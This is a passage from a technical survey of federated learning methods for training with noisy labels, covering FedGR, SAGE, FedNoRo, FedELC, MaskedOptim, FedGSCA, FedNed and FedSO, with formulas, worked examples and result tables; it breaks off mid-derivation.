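FedGR relies on the global model more directly. On CIFAR it starts with a warm-up of 100 rounds out of 500, in which the server makes sure that every client takes part. After that, a round works like this:

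1. The client computes the loss of each image under the global model it has just received, and averages it with the image's losses from earlier rounds.
2. It later sends these averages to the server along with its model. The server pools them from all participating clients and fits two bell curves. From these it obtains $q_i$, the probability that label $i$ is correct, and $r_k$, the share of client $k$'s labels that look wrong. The client receives the results the next time it takes part.
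3. The client asks the global model for a hard pseudo-label $\hat y_i$, using a lightly altered copy of the image. The pseudo-label counts only if its probability is at least 0.9.
4. The client chooses a training label $\tilde y_i$ by the rule below and trains on heavily altered copies of the images.

$$\tilde y_i = \begin{cases} y_i & \text{if } r_k < 0.8 \text{ and the label looks correct},\\ q_i\,y_i + (1-q_i)\,\hat y_i & \text{if } r_k < 0.8 \text{ and the label looks wrong},\\ \hat y_i & \text{if } r_k \ge 0.8 . \end{cases}$$

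Averaging the losses over time partly protects against late memorization. If an image had a loss of 3.0 in each of its first five rounds and 0.2 in each of the next five, its average is still 1.6, so the server can flag the label even though the model now fits it.

Suppose the truck labelled "automobile" has $q_i = 0.2$ and the global model gives truck a probability of 0.93. At a client with moderate noise, the training label becomes 0.8 truck and 0.2 automobile. At a client with $r_k$ above 0.8, it becomes entirely truck. If the global model gave truck a probability of only 0.7, there would be no pseudo-label, so the first client would train on "automobile" with a weight of 0.2 and the second would learn nothing from the image's label.

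According to *Learning Locally, Revising Globally*, the last case of the rule also covers clients with complex noise, such as asymmetric noise. But the formula tests only the estimated noise rate. For a client with 40% asymmetric noise, that estimate should stay well below 0.8, so FedGR would keep all of the client's labels that look correct, including wrong ones with a low loss.

### The averaged local model

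The global model may fit a client's data poorly, and its predictions may seldom reach 0.9. FedGR therefore adds a second teacher, a running average of the client's own model parameters. At the start of a round the client moves this averaged model slightly towards the global one, and after each training step it moves it towards the local one:

$$w_k^{avg} \leftarrow 0.9\,w_k^{avg} + 0.1\,w \ \text{ (start of round)}, \qquad w_k^{avg} \leftarrow 0.99\,w_k^{avg} + 0.01\,w_k \ \text{ (each step)}.$$

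The local model trains to match the averaged model's predictions from the start of the round. These predictions stay fixed during local training, as RoFL's pseudo-labels do.

Local training changes FedGR's averaged model much more than the global correction does. A client that makes ten passes over 500 images in batches of 32 takes about 160 steps. The averaged model keeps 99% of its previous weights at each step, so local training replaces about four fifths of it ($0.99^{160} \approx 0.2$). The next reset moves it only a tenth of the way towards the global model. Reducing this correction to 1% lowered accuracy from 83.9% to 79.9% in the hardest IID test. FedGR discards the averaged model and starts again from the global one if a client's estimated noise rate is at least 80% and fewer than half of its images have reliable labels.

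The last term of the loss pushes the features that the local model computes from a heavily altered copy of an image towards those that the global model computes from a lightly altered copy. This term doesn't use labels, so a wrong label cannot affect it directly.

### What relabelling contributed

The next table compares FedGR with the strongest of eight other methods in each setting. Noisy clients have noise rates of 50 to 100% under symmetric noise and 20 to 40% under asymmetric noise. Accuracy is the average over the last ten rounds. Co-teaching trains two networks that choose low-loss examples for each other.

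| Split and noise | Noisy clients | CIFAR-10, best other | FedGR | CIFAR-100, best other | FedGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IID, symmetric | 60% | 92.0% (FedCorr) | 92.1% | 58.3% (FedCorr) | 63.2% |
| IID, symmetric | All | 68.5% (DivideMix) | 83.9% | 35.4% (DivideMix) | 35.3% |
| IID, asymmetric | 60% | 93.7% (FedDiv) | 93.4% | 69.4% (FedDiv) | 69.1% |
| IID, asymmetric | All | 92.9% (FedDiv) | 91.6% | 60.3% (FedDiv) | 63.0% |
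| Non-IID, symmetric | 60% | 78.9% (FedCorr) | 82.0% | 55.8% (FedCorr) | 57.8% |
| Non-IID, symmetric | All | 38.4% (DivideMix) | 63.6% | 27.3% (DivideMix) | 30.3% |
| Non-IID, asymmetric | 60% | 76.2% (Co-teaching) | 86.8% | 61.3% (FedCorr) | 65.6% |
| Non-IID, asymmetric | All | 72.9% (Co-teaching) | 83.7% | 52.5% (DivideMix) | 56.5% |

FedGR's largest gains are on non-IID CIFAR-10, including in settings where every client is noisy. Amgain and colleagues expect methods that rely on a robust global model to fail in those settings. On IID data, FedGR is often level with the best competing method or slightly behind it. On Clothing1M, it reached 71.2% on IID data and 68.5% on non-IID data, compared with 69.6% and 67.9% for FedAvg.

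Removing parts of the method on CIFAR-10, with every client noisy, gave these results:

| Version | IID, symmetric | IID, asymmetric | Non-IID, symmetric | Non-IID, asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full FedGR | 83.9% | 91.6% | 63.6% | 83.7% |
| Each client sorts its own losses | 54.6% | 87.5% | 45.5% | 83.5% |
| No relabelling | 75.2% | 90.4% | 59.5% | 82.9% |
| No averaged local model | 78.1% | 91.5% | 51.1% | 80.1% |
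| No representation term | 81.5% | 91.2% | 58.2% | 81.8% |
| No heavy image alterations | 34.5% | 80.5% | 18.4% | 59.7% |

Relabelling clearly helps under heavy symmetric noise on IID data, where accuracy falls from 83.91% to 75.23% if clients train only on the labels that look correct. In the two asymmetric columns, it falls by about one point or less. Under heavy noise, sorting the losses at the server matters much more than relabelling, as sharing the filter did in FedDiv. The heavy alterations matter most, as they did in Robust LR, so part of FedGR's lead may come from using stronger alterations than some of its rivals.

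FedGR is also sensitive to its settings. On non-IID CIFAR-10 with heavy symmetric noise, raising the weight of the representation term from 0.1 to 0.2, the value used for CIFAR-100, lowered accuracy from 63.6% to 24.5%.

### Do the clients' errors cancel?

*Learning Locally, Revising Globally* offers an explanation for why the global model memorizes wrong labels more slowly. All clients learn similar things from correct labels, so those parts of their updates reinforce each other when the server averages them. Wrong labels pull different clients in different directions, so those parts mostly cancel. Local training also restarts from the global model each round, which interrupts memorization before it has gone far.

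A simple calculation shows what the argument depends on. Suppose $m$ equally large clients each send the same useful update plus an error of variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two clients have correlation $\kappa$. The variance of the error in the average is then

$$\sigma^2\left(\kappa + \frac{1-\kappa}{m}\right).$$

With ten clients, 10% of the variance remains if their errors are unrelated, and 55% remains if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, adding more clients cannot reduce the remaining share below 50%.

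When client models are averaged, cancellation should slow down learning the correct labels of unusual images as well as memorizing wrong labels. Both depend on a single client, because only one client holds any given image. This slowdown fits the low accuracy of Kim and colleagues' non-IID global model on correctly labelled images.

The two papers' figures seem to conflict. On CIFAR-10 with moderate noise, *Learning Locally, Revising Globally* found that the global model memorized at most about 30% of wrong labels, while Kim and colleagues measured 72.3% on IID data. The experiments differed in almost every respect:

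| | FLR paper, IID | FedGR paper |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels overall | About 36% | 15 to 19% |
| Noise rates at noisy clients | 0 to 100% | 20 to 40% |
| Clients | 100 | 10 |
| Clients per round | 10 | 2, 5 or 10 |
| Images per client, IID | 500 | 5,000 |
| Rounds | 300 in the learning curves | 200 |
| Learning rate | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The higher noise rate, smaller client data sets, larger training steps and longer training in Kim and colleagues' experiment should all increase memorization. Nobody has varied these one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most. The 30% is not a general upper limit, since Peng and colleagues measured 59 to 68% in federated models on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-N.

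Different amounts of training also complicate the comparison with pooled data. *Learning Locally, Revising Globally* trained its pooled model for 200 passes over the data. The federated model made only about 40 passes when two of ten clients trained per round, with one local pass each, so it had less opportunity to memorize. The paper reports the same pattern with all ten clients and ten local passes, which came to 2,000 passes. This is good evidence that undertraining isn't the whole explanation. But the tests with 50% and 80% noise used only the 40-pass setting, and all these experiments used a single random seed.

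Slower memorization doesn't necessarily make the federated model more accurate than a pooled one. Kim and colleagues trained both on CIFAR-100 with the same kind of label corruption. The pooled model's best accuracy was 50.6%, while FedAvg reached 43.0%. *FedEFC* (2025) argues that label noise often does more harm in federated training because the server averages corrupted updates into the model. Its method therefore stops ordinary training early, then corrects the loss for label noise.

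### Is there a safe early period?

Warm-ups rely on an early period of improvement, but in FNBench, Jiang and colleagues did not consistently see test accuracy rise and then fall when noise rates differed between clients, with either IID or non-IID data. They concluded that the usual account of memorization does not fully explain what happens in federated learning.

*Learning Locally, Revising Globally* also reports that the global model's test accuracy doesn't fall, but interprets this as robustness. The accuracy curve alone doesn't show whether the model is robust. Accuracy may keep rising because the model ignores the wrong labels, or because it is still learning enough from correct labels to offset the harm from wrong ones. The curve could also lack a peak because the wrong labels did harm from the first round.

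Directly counting the mislabelled images whose true class the global model predicts is more informative, and Kim and colleagues did this with noise rates that differed between clients. On IID data, the count rose early in training, then fell as the model memorized the wrong labels. An early period of improvement can therefore occur under unequal noise rates. FNBench's main experiments lasted only 120 rounds, so slow memorization might not have lowered test accuracy by the end.

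The main FedGR experiments, which ran for 500 rounds with 100 clients, also show accuracy falling after its peak under heavy noise. On IID data with symmetric noise at 60% of clients, FedAvg reached 70.9% in its best round but averaged only 61.6% over the last ten. With no noise, the figures were 92.7% and 92.6%, so ordinary fluctuation can't explain the drop. The global model's advantage is probably largest before this decline.

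### When clients make the same mistakes

If the cancellation argument is right, shared mistakes should be harder to remove, and Peng and colleagues tested this directly. They kept the same mislabelled images at each client and the same number of wrong classes per true class, and changed only whether clients chose those wrong classes independently or from a common ranking. On CIFAR-10, a global model's predictions for images whose labels it had not trained on matched the wrong label 4.7% of the time when clients chose independently and 11.2% of the time when they used the common ranking. The model could not have memorized those labels, so it had learned the same confusion from other images, many of them at other clients.

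Human annotators produce the same effect. The rate was 13.0% on CIFAR-10N and 12.4% on CIFAR-100N, even though the model had again not trained on these labels.

But shared mistakes don't always lower accuracy much. In FNBench, clients had noise rates of up to 40%. FedAvg's F1 score on CIFAR-10 was lower under pair flips than under symmetric noise when clients held shards of the data (54.3 versus 60.1), but slightly higher on both Dirichlet splits. At these rates, the true label is still the most common one in each class, so a model can still learn the class from typical images.

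Clothing1M may be a better test of shared errors, since its clients all have much the same mistakes. FedGR beat FedAvg by only 0.6 to 1.6 points on it, and *Learning Locally, Revising Globally* argues that the similarity between clients understates FedGR's benefit. A small lead would be expected if averaging doesn't remove shared errors, but the pre-trained network and the natural difficulty of the images could also explain it.

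### When the local and global models disagree

If both models have strengths, a client needs a way to choose between them. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied this choice on data where a few labels are correct and the rest are missing. As the clients' data became more uneven, the local models' confidence in their pseudo-labels rose and the global model's fell. They attribute this to local models overfitting to the classes common at their client, while the global model has to suit every client.

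Their method, SAGE, uses the difference in confidence as a warning. If the local model's top probability exceeds 0.95, the client mixes the two models' hard pseudo-labels, $\hat y^{loc}$ and $\hat y^{glob}$:

$$\tilde y = \lambda\,\hat y^{loc} + (1-\lambda)\,\hat y^{glob}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\kappa\,|c^{loc} - c^{glob}|} .$$

Here $c^{loc}$ and $c^{glob}$ are the local and global models' top probabilities, and $\kappa$ is now a constant that controls how quickly the local model loses influence. If only $c^{glob}$ passes 0.95, the client uses the global model's label, and if neither probability does, the client uses no label.

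Suppose the local model gives automobile 0.98, the global model gives truck 0.58, and $\kappa$ is 2. Then $\lambda$ is about 0.45, and the target is 0.45 automobile and 0.55 truck. But if the global model gave truck 0.97, $\lambda$ would be 0.98 and the client would train almost entirely on "automobile". SAGE gives the global model the least weight when the two models are equally confident, even if they predict different classes.

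The experiments used 20 clients with labels for 10% of the data. The three figures in each cell are for increasingly even splits, with Dirichlet parameters of 0.1, 0.5 and 1:

| Source of pseudo-labels | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Local model | 83.0%, 84.4%, 84.7% | 49.3%, 49.7%, 49.6% |
| Global model | 84.6%, 86.1%, 86.7% | 49.0%, 51.8%, 52.2% |
| SAGE | 87.1%, 88.1%, 89.1% | 54.2%, 55.8%, 56.1% |

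Global pseudo-labels were better than local ones in five of the six settings, usually by about two points, but slightly worse on the most uneven CIFAR-100 split. SAGE, which combines the two models, beat both in all six. FLR also found that combining the models was more accurate than relying on either, although it mixes their full predictions and SAGE mixes only their top classes.

SAGE's results show how to limit confirmation bias, but they don't show whether the method would work with wrong labels. A local model that has memorized the label "automobile" for a truck will be very confident, so SAGE would rightly give more weight to a less confident global model. But mixing the two models' predictions cannot help when both have learned to confuse the same classes.

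## FedNoRo, FedELC and FedGSCA: unreliable clients and rare classes

Local and global models can make the same errors even when wrong labels aren't the cause. If a class is rare at every client, both models become biased toward the common classes, and the predictions of both may contradict a correct label. FedNoRo, FedELC and FedNed first identify unreliable clients and then treat their labels differently. A rare class can cause errors at either step.

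### How a rare class disappears

Suppose a federation has 1,000 correctly labelled skin images, 950 of moles and 50 of melanomas (invented numbers). One melanoma has ambiguous features, which are four times as common among melanomas as among moles. But moles are 19 times as common overall, so a well-calibrated model puts the odds of melanoma at 4 to 19, or 17% for melanoma and 83% for mole.

The correct label "melanoma" now has a loss of 1.75, so a filter may flag it as wrong. The prediction "mole" is confident enough to pass the thresholds of FedDiv (0.75) and FedCorr's CIFAR experiments (0.5), so the client changes the label to "mole". If an annotator had wrongly labelled the same image "mole", the loss would have been 0.19 and the label would have stayed.

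Relabelling therefore removes melanoma labels and seldom adds any. Once half of the melanomas are labelled as moles, a model trained on the new labels gives the same image only a 9% probability of melanoma. Even if all 50 were labelled as moles, 95% of the labels would still be right, so overall accuracy would hardly reveal the problem.

Without a label, "mole" would be the best guess for this image, but it is a mistake to ignore the doctor's label. If doctors label 90% of images correctly and their errors don't depend on the image, the label "melanoma" multiplies the odds of melanoma by nine, to 36:19. Melanoma is then the more likely class, with a probability of 65%.

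*CARE* (2026), which addresses data with both wrong labels and rare classes, warns that relabelling without regard to class can lower performance. Methods designed for rare classes, however, assume that labels are correct, so they may amplify the wrong labels in a small class.

One common remedy is logit adjustment. During training, the client adds $\ln \pi_j$ to the model's raw score for each class $j$, where $\pi_j$ is the class's share of the client's labels. The added term accounts for the common class's advantage, so the raw scores only need to reflect the image's features. Without that term, the raw scores would give the ambiguous melanoma odds of 4 to 1 in favour of melanoma, or a probability of 80%. Logit adjustment corrects for class frequency, but the model still has fewer examples of rare diseases to learn from.

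### FedNoRo: judging a client class by class

*FedNoRo* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) explains why a client's average loss doesn't reliably show whether its labels are wrong. A cancer hospital sees more malignant cases than a general hospital. If malignant cases are rare in the federation, the model has a high loss on them, so the cancer hospital appears to have noisy labels even if they are all correct. The loss also depends on which wrong label a case has. A benign case mislabelled "healthy" has a low loss because healthy cases are common, but it would have a high loss if it were mislabelled "malignant".

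Suppose correctly labelled images have an average loss of 0.2 if healthy and 1.0 if malignant. A cancer hospital with equal numbers of both and no wrong labels averages 0.6. At a general hospital where 10% of cases are labelled malignant, wrong labels raise the two losses to 0.5 and 1.3, but the overall average is only 0.58. Comparing overall averages would wrongly flag the cancer hospital, so the losses have to be compared class by class to identify the general hospital.

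In FedNoRo, each client therefore reports its average loss for each class after a warm-up of 10 to 20 rounds with logit adjustment. If a client has no examples of a class, the server fills in the lowest loss any client reported for that class. The server rescales each class's losses to run from 0 to 1, so that a difficult class doesn't dominate. It then sorts the clients into two groups by fitting a two-component Gaussian mixture with one dimension per class.

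Wu and colleagues compared this score with others on ICH, a set of 67,969 brain-scan slices showing five types of bleeding. They divided the slices among 20 clients. "Found" is the share of noisy clients that a score flagged, and "correct" is the share of flagged clients that were noisy.

| Score | 6 noisy clients: found | Correct | 8 noisy clients: found | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedCorr's LID | 100% | 54.5% | 87.5% | 63.6% |
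| FedNoiL's confidence | 16.7% | 8.3% | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Average loss | 94.6% | 57.1% | 78.8% | 60.6% |
| FedNoRo's per-class loss | 99.7% | 98.8% | 90.2% | 100% |

When six of the 20 clients were noisy, FedCorr's score flagged all six, but also five of the 14 clean ones. FedNoiL's score flagged 12 clients, only one of which was noisy.

In the second stage, clients in the clean group train on their labels as usual. Clients in the noisy group also learn from the global model, a technique called distillation. Their loss is

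$$L = \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p, p^{global}) + (1-\lambda)\,\ell(p, y),$$

where KL measures how far the local prediction $p$ is from the global model's slightly sharpened prediction, and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy with the given label $y$. The weight $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 0.8, so the given labels dominate at first and the global model's predictions later. FedNoRo doesn't try to tell right labels from wrong ones within a client. Late in training, a correct label at a noisy client has a weight of only 0.2, so a confident wrong prediction can easily outweigh it.

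The server also gives noisy clients less weight when it averages the models. It measures the distance from each noisy client's model to the nearest model in the clean group, divides this by the largest such distance to get $D_k$, and multiplies the client's usual weight by $e^{-D_k}$. The most distant client therefore keeps 37% of its weight, however bad its labels are. If eight of 20 equally large clients were at the maximum distance, their combined share would fall from 40% to about 20%.

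### Medical images, and what distillation added

To create wrong labels, Wu and colleagues trained a separate network on each noisy client's correct labels. Images that were hard for this network to classify were more likely to get a wrong label, usually one to which the network gave a relatively high probability. Besides ICH, they used ISIC 2019, a set of 25,331 images of eight skin diseases. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct predictions in each class, so a rare disease counts as much as a common one. The table gives averages over the last ten rounds.

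| Data | Noisy clients | Their noise rates | FedAvg | FedAvg with logit adjustment | FedCorr | FedCorr with logit adjustment | FedNoRo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICH | 40% | 30 to 50% | 60.1% | 63.9% | 52.6% | 61.3% | 70.1% |
| ICH | 60% | 50 to 70% | 50.4% | 55.0% | 46.1% | 53.9% | 63.3% |
| ISIC | 40% | 50 to 70% | 58.2% | 61.2% | 41.1% | 59.2% | 64.7% |
| ISIC | 60% | 50 to 70% | 49.9% | 56.1% | 37.2% | 54.3% | 60.7% |

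FedCorr was less accurate than plain FedAvg in every row. Logit adjustment raised its accuracy by 8 to 18 points, which is good evidence that rare classes caused much of its low accuracy. FedCorr still never matched FedAvg with the same adjustment. The type of noise may explain part of the remaining gap, because joint optimization could also hardly correct errors that came from another network.

The ablation measures how much FedNoRo depends on each of its two safeguards. All versions use logit adjustment. The figures cover the first and last settings in the table above and are again averages over the last ten rounds.

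| Version | ICH | ISIC |
|---|---|---|
| All clients, neither safeguard | 63.9% | 56.1% |
| Clean group only | 68.1% | 59.2% |
| Distance weighting only | 68.2% | 58.6% |
| Distillation only | 64.0% | 43.6% |
| Both | 70.1% | 60.7% |

Distillation alone did not help on ICH and lowered accuracy on ISIC by 12.5 points. Wu and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate soft labels from a global model that the noisy clients had damaged. Once distance weighting had limited those clients' influence, distillation added about two points on both data sets. Training without the noisy clients came within about two points of the full method.

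Sorting clients into reliable and unreliable makes little sense when all of them are unreliable, each for different classes. *One Round Is All You Need* (2026) studies hospitals that each label only some diseases and record the others as absent, so every hospital has wrong labels for the diseases it doesn't check. The paper skips FedNoRo's client detection and applies only FedNoRo's second stage.

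### FedELC: labels learned by gradient descent

FedNoRo reduces the influence of wrong labels but doesn't correct them. FedELC, introduced in *Tackling Noisy Clients in Federated Learning with End-to-end Label Correction* (Jiang, Xue and colleagues, 2024), keeps FedNoRo's client detection and distance weighting but replaces distillation with labels that change during training. This idea comes from *Probabilistic End-to-end Noise Correction for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2019), which treats each image's label as a set of numbers to be learned alongside the network's parameters.

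At a noisy client, each image has one adjustable number per class. The number for the given label starts at 10 and the others at 0. A softmax turns them into a learned label $y^d$, a list of probabilities that add up to one. With ten classes, the given label starts with a probability of 0.9996. At each step, gradient descent adjusts both the network and the learned label to reduce

$$L = \ell(p, y^d) - \alpha \ln y^d_{given} - \beta \sum_j p_j \ln p_j .$$

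The first term measures how much the prediction and the learned label differ. On its own, it would allow the shortcut known from joint optimization, in which the label changes to match the prediction.

The $\alpha$ term prevents this by penalizing a learned label that gives the original label a low probability. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the penalty is 0.14 when that probability is 0.5, 0.46 when it is 0.1 and 0.92 when it is 0.01. The original label affects the network only through the learned label. The $\beta$ term, weighted at 0.5, is the entropy penalty that joint optimization and RoFL also use.

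In the published algorithm, a client also resets its learned labels to the given ones each time it takes part, which limits how far the two can diverge. A wrong correction therefore doesn't carry over directly, but it can still return through the global model, which has learned from it.

After local training, the client averages the learned label with the model's prediction, multiplies the result by 10 and applies another softmax. An average of 0.6 for truck and 0.4 for automobile becomes about 0.87 and 0.12. The final label can therefore give one class a high probability even if the two classes were close in the average.

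FedELC uses logit adjustment to protect rare classes during the warm-up and at clean clients, but the loss for noisy clients doesn't include it. The model can therefore favour a client's common classes at the noisy clients, where FedELC changes labels. The $\alpha$ term is also the same for every class. The predictions come from the local model while it trains, so they are less stable than RoFL's global pseudo-labels.

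### MaskedOptim, and how accurate the learned labels are

MaskedOptim, FedELC's successor, limits the harm from the entropy penalty (Jiang, Wen and colleagues, 2025, *Robust Federated Learning against Noisy Clients via Masked Optimization*). It applies the penalty only to the 80% of each batch with the lowest loss, reduces the penalty's weight to 0.1 and raises $\alpha$ to 0.5. A noisy client also mixes 20% of the received global model into its own before sending the result back.

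The server takes the geometric median of the clients' models, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, instead of their average. A few unusual models have little effect on the median. This helps if the unusual models come from bad labels, but a hospital with unusual patients may also send an unusual model.

The next table shows results from Jiang, Wen and colleagues' tests on non-IID data with 100 clients. It lists recall averaged over the ten classes, which equals accuracy here because the test set is balanced.

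| Data and noise | FedAvg | FedNoRo | FedELC | MaskedOptim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric up to 40% | 63.0% | 70.8% | 71.2% | 71.3% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric up to 80% | 45.3% | 57.4% | 59.8% | 61.7% |
| CIFAR-10, pair flips up to 40% | 64.7% | 72.6% | 73.5% | 73.5% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | 73.4% | 81.3% | 81.3% | 81.4% |

FedNoRo already accounts for most of the improvement over FedAvg. Learned labels add at most 2.4 points and make no difference with human errors. On news articles with up to 40% symmetric noise, MaskedOptim's F1 score was 63.0% and FedAvg's was 63.1%. On CIFAR-10 with the same noise, removing the mask lowered accuracy from 72.4% to 70.3%. Replacing the geometric median with FedNoRo's distance weighting lowered it to 70.1%, while plain averaging gave 71.7%, so distance weighting doesn't always help.

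CIFAR-10 has equally many images of every class, so these experiments test uneven clients but not classes that are rare everywhere.

Both teams also plotted how often the learned labels matched the true ones, but didn't state percentages. FedELC's labels were more accurate than those from joint optimization, and MaskedOptim's were about as accurate as FedELC's. Comparing them with the labels the clients already had is more useful. If noise rises evenly from 0% to 40% across the clients, the noisier half has 30% wrong labels on average, so corrected labels are an improvement only if more than 70% of them are right. Beating joint optimization doesn't prove that they are, because joint optimization's test accuracy in these experiments was below 70%.

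FedELC corrects the labels of clients it groups as "noisy" and trusts those of clients it groups as "clean". On CIFAR-N, Jiang, Xue and colleagues found that both groups had about 40% wrong labels, so FedELC had no good reason to treat them differently. They also suggest a safer use for the learned labels, in which clients recheck the images where the learned and given labels disagree. For a rare disease, a doctor could then reject a wrong correction before anyone trains on it.

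### FedGSCA: a threshold for each class

*FedGSCA* (Ye, Huangfu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a fixed confidence threshold excludes rare classes, because models tend to be less confident about them. The method begins with a shared loss filter like FedDiv's, but a label's probability of being correct must reach a cutoff between 0.5 and 0.8. The cutoff is higher when the client's losses are widely spread. As in FedDiv, a client keeps all its labels if the filter flags fewer than about 10% of them. Otherwise it drops the flagged labels and uses the global model to predict new ones.

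A pseudo-label for class $c$ must reach the threshold

$$\zeta_c = 0.8 \times \frac{A_c}{\max_j A_j},$$

where Ye and colleagues describe $A_c$ as the global model's average confidence in class $c$ on the client's clean images. Suppose the model predicts "normal" for 90% of these images with an average confidence of 0.95, and "ulcer" for 5% of them with an average of 0.70. The threshold is then 0.8 for "normal" and 0.59 for "ulcer".

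The printed formula, however, divides each class's total confidence by the number of clean images in all classes, not just in that class. The values of $A_c$ would then be 0.855 and 0.035, and the threshold for "ulcer" would be 0.03. With ten classes, the top prediction always has a probability of at least 0.1, so every "ulcer" prediction would pass.

Under either reading, lower thresholds allow more pseudo-labels for rare classes, but an image of a rare class can still receive a common label. The ambiguous melanoma would still be labeled a mole, because a prediction of 83% passes the threshold of 0.8 for the most common class.

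The client then trains with a loss that can accept more than one label. It treats the current label as plausible, along with any class to which the local model gives a probability of at least $b$. This cutoff falls from 0.75 to 0.55 during training, so at most one other class can qualify. If $P$ is the set of plausible classes, the training target is

$$p^r_j = \begin{cases} 0.95\; p_j \,/ \sum_{k \in P} p_k & \text{if } j \in P,\\ 0.05\; p_j \,/ \sum_{k \notin P} p_k & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

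and the loss is zero if the classes outside $P$ have a combined probability of at most 0.05.

For the truck labelled "automobile", suppose the model predicts 0.7 for truck and 0.2 for automobile. Early in training, only "automobile" is treated as plausible, so the target gives it 0.95. Late in training, "truck" is plausible too, and the target becomes 0.74 for truck and 0.21 for automobile. These values keep the ratio in the model's prediction, so the client doesn't learn the wrong label or come to favour truck over automobile more strongly than the model already does.

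The same tolerance can make a correct label useless for training. If the filter kept the correct label "melanoma" but the model predicted "mole" with probability 0.83 and "melanoma" with 0.17, both classes would count as plausible and the loss would be zero. The label could have improved the model's recognition of melanoma, but with zero loss it would have no effect.

Ye and colleagues tested FedGSCA with three or four clients. The most realistic data set, Chaoyang, consists of colon-tissue images labelled by three pathologists, who disagreed on about 40% of the training images. For those images, the researchers used the label of one pathologist chosen at random. F1 scores averaged over the four classes were 69.3% for FedAvg, 75.3% for FedNoRo and 76.9% for FedGSCA. Another data set, Kvasir-Capsule, consists of images from swallowable cameras. In that test, one client had clean labels and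 the other three each had a different type of noise. The scores were 75.2% for FedAvg, 80.9% for FedNoRo and 85.7% for FedGSCA.

The evidence on rare classes is thin. On Chaoyang, FedGSCA made fewer mistakes than FedGP, the best of the other methods, particularly on adenoma and adenocarcinoma. Adenoma is the smallest class but still makes up 15% of the images, and adenocarcinoma is the largest. Averaged F1 scores weight every class equally but don't show which classes improved.

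On Chaoyang, removing the adaptive threshold lowered the score by 0.7 points, and removing the tolerant loss lowered it by 1.3. On photographs of the retina, changing the base threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 or 0.9 changed the score by at most 0.05 points.

### FedNed: using a bad model as a warning

Some clients may have so many wrong labels that giving their models even a small weight in the average lowers accuracy. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning with Extremely Noisy Clients via Negative Distillation*, combined eight clean clients with two whose labels were 99% wrong. Giving a bad client's model any weight lowered accuracy, so leaving it out was better than reducing its weight, as FedNoRo does.

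Their method, FedNed, identifies such clients by how uncertain their models are. The server runs each model several times with dropout on a small set of public images and averages the predictions. If they are spread too evenly over the classes, it treats the client as extremely noisy. From then on, the client trains two models:

- One model learns from the global model's pseudo-labels. It joins the average if the server doesn't find it too uncertain as well.
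- The other learns from the client's given labels. The server keeps it out of the average and uses it as a "bad teacher".

In negative distillation, the server trains the global model to make predictions that differ from the bad teacher's on the public images. It takes the reciprocal of each probability the teacher predicts and applies a softmax to the results to get the target. The class to which the teacher gives the lowest probability has the highest probability in the target.

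This can work because labels that are almost all wrong still contain information. With ten classes and 99% symmetric noise, only 1% of trucks have the label "truck", while each wrong label appears on 11% of them. A model that learned this pattern would give the true class the lowest probability, and taking reciprocals would rank it first. At 60% noise, "truck" would still be the most common label for trucks, so the same procedure would push the global model away from the right answer. FedNed therefore depends on correctly identifying the extremely noisy clients.

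FedNed needs no labelled data on the server, and the public images it uses don't have to resemble the clients' data. On CIFAR-10, Lu and colleagues reached 85.0% accuracy with 128 images from CIFAR-100, 84.9% with handwritten digits and 83.6% with synthetic images. FedNoRo reached 82.4%.

With five of 20 clients at 99% noise, the ablation gave these results on CIFAR-10:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
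| FedAvg | 74.3% |
| Extremely noisy clients left out | 80.0% |
| Left out, plus pseudo-labels | 81.3% |
| Left out, plus negative distillation | 81.9% |
| All parts | 82.1% |

Leaving out the bad models accounts for 5.7 of the 7.8 points FedNed gains. The global model's pseudo-labels add 1.4 points on their own but only 0.2 when negative distillation is also used. If no client is extremely noisy, FedNed reduces to FedAvg, so it does nothing about moderate label noise. Lu and colleagues suggest combining it with a method designed for moderate noise.

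## FedSO: labels judged by a model that never trained on them

Nearly every method so far, even FedCorr with its fine-tuning stage, checks a label with a model that has trained on that label. Peng and colleagues published FedSO (federated second opinion) in November 2026. It uses only out-of-fold predictions, which come from a model that never saw the label in question. FedSO gives doubtful labels less weight in training and doesn't change any of them.

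### Two teachers and a student

FedSO trains four networks in turn:

1. All clients first train an encoder, the part of the network that computes features, for 100 rounds without labels. This contrastive learning makes two altered copies of each image and trains the network to give them similar features, while different images get different ones.
2. Each client splits its data into halves A and B and puts duplicate images in the same half. FedAvg trains teacher A on every client's A half and teacher B on every client's B half, for 60 rounds each. Both start from the encoder.
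3. Teacher A predicts the classes of the B images, and teacher B those of the A images.
4. Each client estimates how common each true class is in its own data and which labels its annotators give to each class. It combines these estimates with the teachers' predictions to compute the trust $w$ of each label, which is the probability that the label is right.
5. A student, also starting from the encoder, trains with FedAvg on all the original labels. The client multiplies each example's loss by the label's trust, divided by the average trust across the federation.

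The clients compute the trust once, before the student starts, so the student's mistakes cannot affect its own training weights.

FedSO trains its two teachers across all clients because, as with FedGR, different clients' errors partly cancel. If a client instead trained both teachers alone, each on one half of its own data, a teacher could learn the annotators' habits from one half and repeat them on the other, because the same annotators labelled both.

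### From a prediction to a probability that the label is right

A teacher's prediction describes only the image. How far to believe the label also depends on the client that supplied it. For an image with the label $j$, let $q_c$ be the teacher's probability for class $c$ and $m_c$ its average probability for that class over many images. Let $\pi_c$ be the share of the client's images that truly belong to class $c$, and $T_{cj}$ the probability that the client labels such an image $j$. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the true class is $c$:

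$$P(c \mid \text{image}, j) = \frac{(q_c/m_c)\,\pi_c\,T_{cj}}{\sum_{c'} (q_{c'}/m_{c'})\,\pi_{c'}\,T_{c'j}} .$$

Dividing by $m_c$ removes the class frequencies that the teacher learned from the whole federation, and multiplying by $\pi_c$ puts in the client's own. The trust $w$ is the value of this formula for $c = j$. Its odds are the term for $j$ divided by the sum of all the other terms:

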